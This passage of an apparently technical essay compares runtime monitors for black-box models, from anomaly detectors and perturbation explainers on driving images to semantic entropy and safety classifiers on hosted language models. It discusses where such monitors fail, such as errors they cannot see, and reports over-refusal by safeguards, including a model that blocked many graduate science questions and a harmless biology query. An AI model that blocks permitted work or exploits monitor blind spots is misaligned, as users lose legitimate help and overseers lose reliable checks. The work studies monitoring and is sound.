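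*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) monitors a type of model for tabular data by combining a signal that a shift is present with an estimate of the harm. The observer raises an alarm only if both exceed their thresholds. The estimate of harm can only cancel alarms, so false alarms on harmless shifts are no more frequent than with the first signal alone. However, the observer misses any harm that occurs without a detectable shift, which the paper considers rare for this type of model. According to the paper, no absolute limit on false alarms is possible once the distribution has shifted. The guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas does hold under a shift, because their observer has the true labels.

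*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticises *WATCH* and the method of Amoukou and colleagues for raising a statistical alarm without giving the operator a procedure for responding. The right response depends on the cause. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. They reproduce each change on older data with known labels and measure how the model performs, which also shows how much a repair would help. In their experiments on real data with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates.

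A carmaker could apply the same idea to images that have become darker. If the cause is the season, it could test the network on labelled winter images. If the cause is a faulty exposure setting, it could darken its labelled summer images by the same amount and measure the mIoU. The two tests might give quite different results, and the carmaker cannot tell from a window of dark images which one applies.

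## What each design costs in online use

Finding out why a fleet's images have become darker can take an engineer days, but an observer that checks each map before the car uses it has a fraction of a second. Houben and colleagues consider anomaly-detecting observers better suited to online use because they do not alter the model's input. They do not explain why altering the input is a drawback, but the most obvious reason is that every altered copy costs a query. The argument would then run as follows:

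1. A system in use has time for only a few extra queries per input.
2. Explaining an output takes many queries.
3. Detecting an anomaly takes none.

The first two statements have important exceptions, and the third leaves out most of what an anomaly detector requires. If all three hold, anomaly detection is the better choice when time is short.

### How long the queries take

If an observer sends Q queries and the model processes B of them at a time, the answers take

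$$T = \left\lceil \frac{Q}{B} \right\rceil t_B ,$$

where t_B is the time for one batch and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the road network takes 20 ms per image, handles one query at a time and receives 30 frames a second. Each frame leaves 33 ms, and the network needs 20 of them for its own map. The remaining 13 ms are too short for even one extra query, so the carmaker installs a second copy of the network for the observer.

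| Method | Queries | Time | Frames that arrive meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed copy | 1 | 0.02 s | Less than 1 |
| Two altered copies | 2 | 0.04 s | About 1 |
| Occlusion on a 14 × 14 grid | 196 | 3.9 s | 118 |
| LIME | 5,000 | 100 s | 3,000 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 160 s | 4,800 |

At 108 km/h, the car travels 118 metres before the occlusion map is ready and three kilometres before LIME finishes. Without the second copy, the network can process only 20 extra queries a second between frames, so the occlusion map takes almost ten seconds.

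An autoencoder sends no queries to the monitored model and needs only one pass. In *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2023) point out that this pass can run before the monitored model or at the same time. If the autoencoder runs in parallel on a separate processor and takes 15 ms, its result is ready 5 ms before the map. If it runs first and rejects the image, the system can skip the model. Checking the highest softmax score takes almost no time. Some anomaly detectors do add a delay, such as the method of Haldimann and colleagues, which generates an image from the finished map and so cannot start until the network is done.

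Some online applications handle inputs far less often than 30 frames a second. Weiss and Tonella give the example of a camera in a national park that photographs and classifies whatever is in front of it every 15 seconds. That is enough time for 750 queries of 20 ms each, so occlusion would fit, but LIME with 5,000 samples would not. There is time for both when a scan waits several minutes for a radiologist. Since the shortage of time is specific to cars and similar machines, an engineer should work out how many queries each application has time for.

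### Batches and small checks

Occlusion, LIME and RISE can send many perturbed images at once, because none depends on the network's answer to another. If a processor takes 100 ms for a batch of 49 images, the 196 occlusions take four batches, or 0.4 s, and LIME's 5,000 samples take 10.3 s. With 196 copies of the network running in parallel, the occlusion map would take 20 ms. The total computation would stay the same, however, and explaining every frame at 30 frames a second would require 5,880 extra queries a second.

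A search for the smallest deletion mask benefits less from batching, because each step starts from the previous step's result. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, write that such a search normally takes more than 100 steps.

Sensitivity checks, which the survey also counts as model-explaining, are a clearer exception to the rule that such observers need many queries. VisionGuard needs only one altered copy, and feature squeezing needs a few. If the road network can process three images together in 25 ms, a check with two altered copies fits into the time between frames and delays the map by only 5 ms. Time is therefore not a good reason to prefer anomaly detection to these checks.

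### Explainers that answer in one pass

Another way to save time is to train a network to predict the attribution map directly from the input. Researchers call this amortization because it does the heavy computation once, during training, and uses the result for all later explanations.

Dabkowski and Gal trained such a network on 250,000 photographs to produce the masks that a search would find. The network processes more than a hundred images a second on what they call a standard GPU, and they suggest using it to explain the decisions of autonomous vehicles. Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020), in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, did the same for mammograms, filling the masked regions with inpainted healthy tissue. Their network produces 75 maps a second on an NVIDIA Titan RTX.

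Neither method works with query access alone. Dabkowski and Gal's network is trained with gradients that pass through the classifier, though it runs without the classifier after training. The network of Lenis and colleagues uses the classifier's own layers as its first half. A buyer could train a surrogate, a network that imitates the black box, and apply either method to it, a use of surrogates that Houben and colleagues describe. The maps would then explain the surrogate, which may rely on different parts of the image than the black box does.

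Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train a one-pass explainer from outputs alone. It estimates Shapley values. For an image divided into cells, let v(s) be the model's score when only the cells in the set s are visible, and let φ(x) be the explainer's attributions for the image x. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(v(s) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in s} \phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

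over many images and random sets of cells, so the attributions of the visible cells should add up to the rise in the score. On the stop sign with two stickers, the score is 0.80 if at least one sticker is visible and 0.10 otherwise. The Shapley values are 0.35 for each sticker and zero for the other cells. They predict the score exactly when both stickers are visible, but predict a rise of 0.35 instead of 0.70 when only one is. No fixed set of attributions can fit both cases, and the Shapley values are the best compromise under the weights that Jethani and colleagues use.

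v(s) comes from a surrogate trained to predict, from a partly hidden image, what the original model would output for the complete one. The original model processes only unaltered training images, which takes about 17 minutes for a buyer with 50,000 images and a model that takes 20 ms per image. The survey's reason for preferring anomaly detection doesn't account for an observer like this, which explains the model without ever sending it an altered input.

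Jethani and colleagues measured how long several methods took to explain 1,000 images on one NVIDIA Tesla V100 and eight cores of an Intel Xeon Gold 6148. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for each image separately, by querying the model with random sets of cells hidden. The table converts their results into time per image. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | What it uses for each image | CIFAR10 | Imagenette | Training beforehand |
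|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Queries | 27 s | 65 s | None |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 55 ms | 55 ms | None |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and hidden layers | 23 ms | 18 ms | None |
| FastSHAP | One pass of its own network | 2.4 ms | 2.4 ms | 11.6 h and 2.4 h |

FastSHAP's time is an average over 1,000 images, which the network probably processed in batches, so a single image may take longer. Even so, FastSHAP quickly makes up for its training time. On CIFAR10, training it takes as long as explaining about 1,500 images with KernelSHAP, and a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers that many in 51 seconds.

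FastSHAP's speed did not make its maps obviously worse. When Jethani and colleagues removed the most important regions first, accuracy fell faster with FastSHAP's maps than with KernelSHAP's. When they restored the most important regions first, a version of KernelSHAP that used the surrogate did somewhat better than FastSHAP. On tabular data, where they could compute nearly exact Shapley values, the best method that queries the model needed at least 200 evaluations per input to match FastSHAP. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, a 2023 paper, confirms that sampling-based methods still have to trade accuracy for speed.

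Later work has extended the idea to other kinds of input. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to models of physical processes such as airflow, where the measuring points can differ between inputs. It mentions continuous monitoring as a reason for wanting fast explanations. For text, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a simpler method of computing reliable explanations slowly for a set of training texts, then training a network to reproduce them. *GRAIL* (2026) does the same for time series and reports average speed-ups of 33 to 257 times, with some loss of faithfulness. It also reports that the first explanation in each run takes about 1.6 s longer than the rest. A car would have to produce that first explanation before it starts driving.

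### What a one-pass explainer does not check

A one-pass explainer predicts the likely explanation from similar inputs in its training data, without querying the model about the current input. If a new kind of sticker on a stop sign misleads the classifier, the explainer may still produce a reassuring map that highlights the lettering, because that is what the classifier normally uses.

Dabkowski and Gal had a related problem when training their network. They gave it an image and the class to explain, and at first they always chose the correct class, so the network learned to ignore the class and mask the most prominent object. They corrected this by giving the network a class absent from the image 30% of the time and penalising any mask it produced for that class. An explainer can easily learn what is in the image instead of what the classifier does with it. They also acknowledge that their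 network might have biases of its own.

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) includes an example in which a language model classified a restaurant review as negative. A slower, more reliable method attributed this partly to the words "not amazing", but the one-pass explainer missed them and highlighted "Better than" instead.

One remedy is to query the model only when the one-pass explanation is probably poor. One way to predict this is to train several explainers from different random starting points and measure how much their attributions vary. If the variation exceeds a threshold, the method computes a second explanation from queries and takes a weighted average of the two. The user sets the threshold by choosing the share of inputs that should get only the one-pass explanation. If that share is 90% and the other inputs need 5,000 queries each, the average is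 500 queries per input. This average is misleading for a car, because the uncertain inputs still take 100 seconds each and are the ones for which the observer most needs an answer.

A test that needs fewer queries is to hide the region that the one-pass explainer ranks highest and query the model once. If the output stays the same, either the map is wrong or the evidence also occurs elsewhere in the image. In the example with the new sticker, hiding the lettering would leave the answer "speed limit" unchanged, so the observer should not rely on the map.

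### Side effects of extra queries

Even when there is enough time for extra queries, they can be expensive, because the owner of a remotely hosted model may charge for each request. Weiss and Tonella report that in 2022 a single request to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could cost up to $0.48. At that price, an explanation that needs 196 queries costs about $94. They add that such fees grow almost in proportion to the number of requests.

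Owners may also limit the number of requests. With a limit of 600 a minute, 196 queries take about 20 seconds and 5,000 take more than eight minutes, however fast the model is. During this time, the system that the observer is meant to protect can make fewer requests of its own, because both share the same limit. An owner may also mistake the observer for an attacker. Houben and colleagues mention a warning system that estimates how much a user could have learned about a model from its answers. Someone trying to copy the model or search for adversarial inputs might also send thousands of slightly different copies of one image.

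The effect on privacy depends on whether the server stores the queries. The owner receives the original image anyway, and a copy with a grey square contains nothing new. But if the queries are stored, the server holds hundreds of versions of the same street or patient, and someone who wants to delete them has to find them all. Plausible infill adds a further risk, because a scan in which a generator has replaced a tumour with healthy tissue could do harm if it ended up in the patient's record.

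Some models keep state, so their outputs also depend on earlier inputs. Houben and colleagues describe video segmentation networks that reuse feature maps from the previous frame. If an observer sends such a network a copy of frame 100 with the pedestrian hidden, the network may reuse that copy's features when it segments frame 101, and the safety check might then cause the car to miss the pedestrian. A second copy of the network avoids this, but it needs the same history as the first. With only query access, the observer cannot save and restore the state. If it can reset the network to an empty state, it can replay the sequence up to the altered frame, but for frame 100 this takes 100 queries per alteration, or 19,600 for the whole occlusion map.

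An anomaly detector avoids all of these problems because it sends nothing to the model. This seems a stronger reason to prefer it than speed, since batching and faster hardware can speed up perturbation but do not help with fees, stored copies or state.

### What an anomaly detector needs instead

Occlusion needs no reference data, so it can explain the first image a model receives. An anomaly detector first needs reference data that cover every condition it should accept as normal. According to Weiss and Tonella, the training data of a remote model are usually unavailable to its users or too large to process easily. A carmaker without its supplier's data would have to record its own images, in different seasons and on different kinds of road, and leave out those that the road network gets wrong.

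Many detectors also need a second network, which uses memory, energy and computing time. Weiss and Tonella call autoencoders fast and efficient compared with methods that run the model many times. But for small devices, they advise against observers that monitor a remote model using only its inputs and outputs, or those plus its training data, because these would probably put a substantial load on the device. A single extra pass adds little to the computing load of a car that already runs a large segmentation network, but it may be too much for the microcontroller in a wildlife camera.

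Each update to the model creates more work. An autoencoder trained on street images needs no retraining if the streets have not changed, but its threshold may no longer be suitable, because the new network may handle snow that made the old one fail. A detector that monitors confidence needs a new threshold if the update changes the network's overall confidence. One-pass explainers require more work, because they have to learn the new model's behaviour from scratch. Training FastSHAP took between two and twelve hours on the hardware that Jethani and colleagues used. Occlusion and LIME need no retraining, only new limits for any alarms based on their maps.

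Detectors that compare whole windows of images are slow in another way. The observer in the earlier example, which raises an alarm at 11 flags in 100 frames, flags 5% of frames in normal driving and 20% after a change in the weather. Just after the change, most of the window still consists of old frames. With k new ones, the expected number of flags is

$$0.05\,(100-k) + 0.20\,k = 5 + 0.15\,k ,$$

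which reaches 11 when k is 40. At 30 frames a second this takes 1.3 s, longer than the batched occlusion map in the earlier example. If the observer samples only one frame a second, it takes 40 s. The sequential tests described earlier can take longer still. An observer that sends no queries can therefore be slower than one that sends hundreds.

### The cost of false alarms

Both kinds of observer raise false alarms, and these can easily cost more than the computation. If π is the share of frames on which the model fails, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

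$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + a\,(1-\pi)} .$$

Suppose the road network fails on one frame in 1,000, and the observer has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. These rates are better than most in the experiments described so far. In 100,000 frames, or about 56 minutes of driving, there are 100 failures. The observer catches 90 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900 frames, so only 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms are genuine.

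Even with a 100% detection rate, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. False alarms tend to come in bursts because successive frames look alike, so a driver would notice fewer separate incidents than there are false alarms.

Whether such an observer is worth having depends on the price of the fallback. If each fallback costs C and each failure it prevents would have cost L, acting on every alarm pays off when

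$$90\,L > 5{,}085\,C ,$$

so the failure has to be at least 57 times as costly as the fallback. Ignoring one uncertain map and relying on the previous one for a thirtieth of a second costs very little, so the observer may be useful for that. A missed pedestrian is far more than 57 times as bad as a moment of gentle braking, but the formula assumes that the costs simply add up. A car that brakes thousands of times an hour is unusable. Asking a person is no solution either at these rates. If someone needs one minute to check each alarm, an hour of driving produces about 90 hours of work.

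A system can use two thresholds, with a minor response at the lower one and a more disruptive response at the higher one. The car might slow down slightly when the score is moderately high and hand over control only when it is extreme. Weiss and Tonella recommend letting operators change the threshold after deployment, for instance when the inputs change or users want more caution.

### Explaining only the flagged inputs

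Anomaly detection takes little compute and explanations are slow, so an observer can combine them in a cascade that runs the detector on every frame and explains only the frames it flags. At the example's rates, the detector flags about 1.5 frames a second. Each occlusion map takes 3.9 s with single queries, so explaining every flagged frame would require six copies of the road network. LIME would require more than 150. One copy could keep up with occlusion only if the detector flagged fewer than one frame in 118, and with LIME only if it flagged fewer than one in 3,000.

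The explanation can help filter the alarms. Suppose it cancels four in five false alarms and, by mistake, one in ten genuine ones. Of the original 5,085 alarms, 81 genuine and 999 false ones remain, so the share of genuine alarms rises from 1.8% to 7.5%. The detection rate falls from 90% to 81%, because the second stage discards some genuine alarms and cannot recover failures that the first stage missed. An explanation would be most useful when a small detail in an ordinary-looking image misleads the model, but such an image may never trigger the detector.

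The delay also limits how the explanation can be used. An occlusion map that arrives after four seconds cannot prevent a collision, but it can still help an engineer understand why the car braked or help a remote operator decide whether to let the car continue. A cascade is better suited to applications such as medical scans, where a flagged case can wait.

### Two supervisors for a remote model

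Weiss and Tonella use a cascade to save queries to an expensive model. Their design, called BiSupervised, combines a small model on the user's device with a large one on a remote server:

1. The small model processes the input, and a first supervisor checks its confidence.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, the system uses the small model's answer.
3. Otherwise, it sends the input to the large model, and a second supervisor checks the confidence of that answer.
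4. If this is too low as well, the system raises a warning or uses a fallback.

In the wildlife camera, the small model can recognise an empty clearing by itself. A picture of an animal in fog goes to the large model, and a picture taken through a muddy lens triggers a warning. Both supervisors use only the models' confidence, so in the survey's terms they are anomaly-detecting observers.

If the small model takes t_l on average, the large one t_r, and a share r of the inputs goes to the large one, the average time per input is

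$$t_l + r\,t_r .$$

Weiss and Tonella tested the design on four tasks, two of which used a version of GPT-3 over the internet. For the other two, they ran the large model on their own workstation, which had an AMD Ryzen Threadripper 1920X processor and no GPU. The table shows how many queries to the large model the design could avoid while remaining about as accurate as the large model alone. The last column applies the formula to their measured times.

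| Task | Queries saved | Average time, large model alone | Average time, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 45% | 0.32 s | 0.23 s |
| Sorting software issues | 40% | 1.08 s | 0.74 s |
| ImageNet photographs | 40% | 0.68 s | 0.43 s |
| Questions about a text | 62% | 0.71 s | 0.29 s |

The figure for the questions comes from the paper's text, while its tables imply savings of 67%. On the first three tasks, the small models alone were 10 to 17 percentage points less accurate than the large ones, so the first supervisor was good at picking out the easy inputs. On the questions, the combination was more accurate than the large model alone (72.2% against 69.5%) when it sent 59% of the inputs to the server, which was possible because the two models made different mistakes. Inputs sent to the server take slightly longer than they would with the large model alone,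 since they pass through both models.

The second supervisor did less well. For the film reviews, Weiss and Tonella set its threshold so that the system rejected 5% of the correct answers. The system then accepted 92% of all inputs and was right on 92% of those, compared with 89.5% for the large model without a supervisor. Calculated from these rounded figures, the share of errors it caught was roughly three in ten. The design beats the small model with its supervisor in most settings, but Weiss and Tonella do not compare it with the large model with its own supervisor. That comparison would show how much safety is lost in exchange for the savings.

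The combination may lose some accuracy because the second supervisor never receives the answers that the first one accepts. Weiss and Tonella tested it with added questions that the text does not answer, using thresholds that rejected 10% of the correct answers. The small model alone was right on 39% of the answers it gave and the combination on 34%, although the combination answered more questions. They suspect that the first supervisor accepted wrong answers from the small model, while the stricter second threshold mostly removed correct answers from the large one.

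Apart from these questions, the test data were mostly similar to the training data, and Weiss and Tonella say the design still needs testing on unusual inputs. If the small model were confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object, the system would not consult the large model, which might have recognised it.

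## Observers for language models reached by query

An insurer that uses a hosted language model to answer customers' questions is in much the same position as the carmaker. It sends text to a developer's server, gets text back and cannot look inside the model. The text is made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one at random according to these probabilities, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

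Observers for such a model can still be divided into those that alter the input and those that leave it alone, since an observer can reword a question as easily as it can cover part of an image. But both kinds lose some of what they relied on with cameras. SelfOracle's autoencoder was trained on the same driving images as the network it monitored. The insurer usually has no access to its model's training text, so it cannot tell which questions are unlike that text.

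The language model's inputs also have no fixed normal range. A road camera delivers street scenes, but the insurer's customers may write in Polish, paste in a police report or ask for a rhyming summary, and the model may handle all of these well. The insurer can flag questions unlike those its customers usually ask, but this does not identify which questions are difficult for the model.

Finally, a language model can answer the same question differently each time because it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If its answer changes after an alteration, the random draw may be the cause, whereas a change in the road network's output had to come from the alteration. Many interfaces have a temperature setting that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, which makes answers more repeatable but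 hides how uncertain the model was. Because two correct answers may share almost no words, an observer has to compare their meanings, which usually requires another model.

### Removing words and passages

LIME works on text if the observer removes words instead of painting superpixels grey. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

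Removing a single word can create the same problem as a grey square, because the remaining sentence may be ungrammatical. It can also change the correct answer. Removing "not" from "flood damage is not covered" reverses its meaning, so the model should change its answer.

Whole passages are easier to remove cleanly. Suppose the insurer's software searches its policy documents for each question and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, the text the model receives. A customer asks whether the policy covers a flooded cellar. The observer removes one passage at a time and asks the model the customer's question ten times with each version of the prompt. The counts here are invented.

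| Passage removed | Answers that say "covered" |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 |
| Flood clause | 7 of 10 |
| Table of excess payments | 9 of 10 |
| Clause from a policy the customer did not buy | 1 of 10 |

The answer depends on a clause that does not apply to this customer, so an alarm is justified. For images, the observer needed an independent outline of the object to check whether the responsible region was plausible. Here, the insurer's database already records which policy each passage belongs to.

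The small differences in the table mean nothing. If the true shares are p and q, and the observer draws n answers for each version, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{n}} .$$

For shares of 0.8 and 0.6 with ten answers per version, the standard error of the difference is 0.2, as large as the difference itself. The observer would need 90 answers per version to make the difference three standard errors. The fall from eight answers in ten to one in ten is more than four standard errors.

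An interface that returns probabilities can remove most of this noise. In 2024, Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite, which deletes random sets of sentences from the documents in a prompt and measures how probable the original answer remains. Much like LIME, it then fits a sparse linear model to these probabilities. But the observer needs access to the probability of a given text, which many hosted models do not provide.

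An observer can also remove all the passages at once. If the model still gives the same answer, it may be drawing on its training or guessing. The answer may be right, since insurance policies resemble each other, but an insurer that wants answers based on its own documents has reason to check the answer.

### Asking the same question in other words

Paraphrase checks are the counterpart of the small changes in feature squeezing. The observer rewrites the question several times without changing its meaning, usually with another language model, and compares the answers. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

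Each paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the original question. "Does my policy cover water in the cellar?" changes the question about flooding because it includes burst pipes, for which the right answer may be different. The observer also has to separate the effect of the wording from that of the random draw. If the original question gets "covered" in nine answers out of ten and the paraphrases get it in five out of ten, the wording probably matters. If both get it in about seven, the answers vary even when the wording stays the same, and repeating the original question would have shown this without the paraphrases.

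Answers can vary a great deal with the prompt. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) report more than 50% inconsistency under what they call prompt multiplicity on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a collection of medical questions. An observer that raised an alarm at any disagreement on such questions would probably stop many correct answers too.

### Semantic entropy

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method in 2024 that repeats the question unchanged and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes its steps:

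1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Group them by meaning. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, compares each new answer with a member of each existing group. If each follows from the other, the new answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is higher the more evenly the answers spread over different meanings.

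The test has to work in both directions because "30 days, in writing" implies "30 days", but "30 days" does not imply "in writing".

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to report a stolen bicycle, and the observer samples ten answers. Six say 30 days in various wordings, three say 14 days, and one says there is no deadline.

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
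| 14 days | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| No deadline | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements, divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.39.

The entropy depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. If all ten answers were worded differently, an observer that compared the texts letter by letter would get the maximum entropy of 2.30, even if they all said 30 days. If two of the six answers say "one month" and the NLI model mistakenly puts them in a separate group, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28 without any change in the answers.

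The calculation in the table, which *SEReDeEP* (2025) calls discrete semantic entropy, uses only the number of answers in each group. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes another variant that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, so it requires an interface that returns token probabilities. Semantic entropy probes avoid repeated sampling by estimating the entropy from the model's hidden states in a single pass, but a customer of a hosted model cannot read those states.

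Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They tested six models on five sets of questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 for separating wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping the answers. The models were from 2023 and had at most 70 billion parameters.

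Semantic entropy fits neither of the survey's categories exactly. It doesn't alter the input, so the rule that separates the two kinds of observer places it with anomaly detection. But it has no record of normal outputs to compare with, apart from the labelled answers used to set its threshold. It also needs as many extra queries as a perturbation method, so the claim that detecting an anomaly takes no extra queries is false for this kind of observer. The insurer can use it without reference data from the model's training, which the insurer could not get.

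Using fewer samples takes less computation but makes the method less reliable. Suppose the model gives one answer 80% of the time and a contradictory one 20% of the time. The probability that all samples agree, making the estimated entropy 0, is 52% for three samples and 11% for ten. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes choosing the number of samples separately for each prompt by adding samples until the estimate is good enough.

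For longer answers, an observer has to check each claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses 25 resampled answers and an NLI model to classify each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The score is the entropy of the split among these three groups. If 15 answers support the claim, 8 do neither and 2 contradict it, the score is 0.87 out of a possible 1.10. The score is 0 when all 25 answers support the claim, but also when all 25 contradict it. The second case should be rare because the claim came from the same model, but an observer should check for it separately.

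### Errors that repeat

A high entropy doesn't always indicate a mistake. A model asked for a good reason to insure a bicycle may give ten different reasons, all of them sound. A low entropy on a wrong answer is a more serious problem. If the model learned an outdated deadline, it may output "30 days" every time, and the observer won't flag the error.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors. It found that all four types of detection method it evaluated had significant trouble with them. It also found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but at least as many self-consistent errors.

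This can lower an observer's detection rate even as the model improves. Suppose that, in 100 answers, a small model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 consistent ones, and a large model makes 10 of each. An observer that catches 80% of inconsistent errors and 10% of consistent ones would catch 25 of the small model's 40 errors, or 63%, but only 9 of the large model's 20, or 45%. A detection rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for its successor. The average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues obtained may also be too high for newer models.

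Ganesh and Shokri similarly conclude that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". The perturbation checks on images also missed stable errors, so the problem is not specific to text. But for language models, a second model can sometimes help, because self-consistent errors often differ between models. *Too Consistent to Detect* adds evidence from the hidden states of a separate verifier model and reports significantly better detection of these errors in three model families. With query access, the insurer could ask another developer's model the same question and compare the answers. This comparison would not reveal an error that both models had learned from the same outdated web page.

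### Classifiers on prompts and answers

Developers mostly monitor their models with classifiers that scan prompts and answers for forbidden content. Like anomaly-detecting observers, these classifiers leave the input unchanged, but unlike an autoencoder, they learn from examples of what to block as well as what to accept. They flag conversations that may be harmful, not answers that are wrong. For example, a classifier trained to find instructions for chemical weapons will not flag an invented reporting deadline.

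Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one model to screen prompts sent to Claude, its language model, and another to screen Claude's answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these first classifiers increased compute by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

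*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both figures. The company first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. This was more accurate but used about 50% more compute. Anthropic then added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes roughly 10% to the large one. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per conversation as the large one, so it accounts for (1/3) / (1/3 + 0.1), or about 77%, of the total. Together with more efficient classifiers, this screening reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

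The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to values that Claude's hidden layers already compute. It uses about a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier did, or roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model. In a trial on real traffic, where its output had no effect, it flagged 0.05% of conversations.

The insurer could not build that version because the probe needs access to the hidden layers, but it could build the two-stage version from text alone. If the exchange classifier adds about 36% to the cost (1.5 × 23.7%), the two-stage version adds roughly 7%. This is an estimate because Anthropic measured the costs with different Claude models.

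In October 2026, Anthropic described another method in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each of Claude's answers, a short added instruction asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. The server still holds the intermediate results it computed for the conversation, so the model only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. According to Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bangladeshi news report, this takes about ten tokens and adds less than 2% to computation, compared with up to 16% for OpenAI's safeguards.

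On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not account for harmful conversations that both missed. A false positive rate of 1% would be too high for refusals, at about twenty times the 0.05% that the probe-based system flagged. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the assessments mark conversations for later review and do not block them, which makes the rate acceptable here. Even so, reviewers would receive 10,000 false flags for every million harmless conversations.

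Self-assessment only loosely fits the definition of an observer, because the same model takes part in the conversation and judges it. The judge improves with every new model, but a gap in the model's knowledge can affect both the answer and the assessment.

### False refusals by topic

A classifier's average rate of false alarms over all traffic is a poor estimate of the rate for a customer whose questions are close to a forbidden subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry.

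Outside tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed the same effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes results from the testing company Vals AI, which let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whatever Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. With this fallback, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93.18%. Counting refusals as failures lowered it to 55.56%, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37% of the questions. The same change lowered the overall score across all of Vals AI's tests only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

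Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate on a model with less strict safeguards than Fable 5, so the figures are not directly comparable. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though it no longer did a few days later. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, which now blocks 85% fewer harmless queries than the initial version, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on the successor, Fable 5.1, produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, and says it deliberately kept a wide safety margin.

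A health insurer should therefore measure the false refusal rate on its own customers' questions. With query access, it can send a sample of harmless questions and count the refusals.

### Refusals by the guard and by the model

Language models refuse many harmful requests because of their own training. Others may be blocked by a guardrail, a classifier placed in front of the model that replaces its answer with a fixed refusal text when it judges a prompt unsafe. Most evaluations report only the total refusal rate, so a high rate does not prove that the guardrail works. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the two sources of refusal in *0%, 45%, or 99%*.

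A blocked prompt never reaches the model, so no prompt can count as both a block and a refusal by the model. They counted the guardrail's blocks by searching for its exact refusal text and used a language model to identify refusals among the remaining answers. The guardrail's share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{blocks by the guardrail}}{\text{blocks by the guardrail} + \text{refusals by the model}} .$$

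An evaluator who has stored the answers can do this without new queries. The following counts are for one guardrail in front of two models, with 100 harmful prompts in each test.

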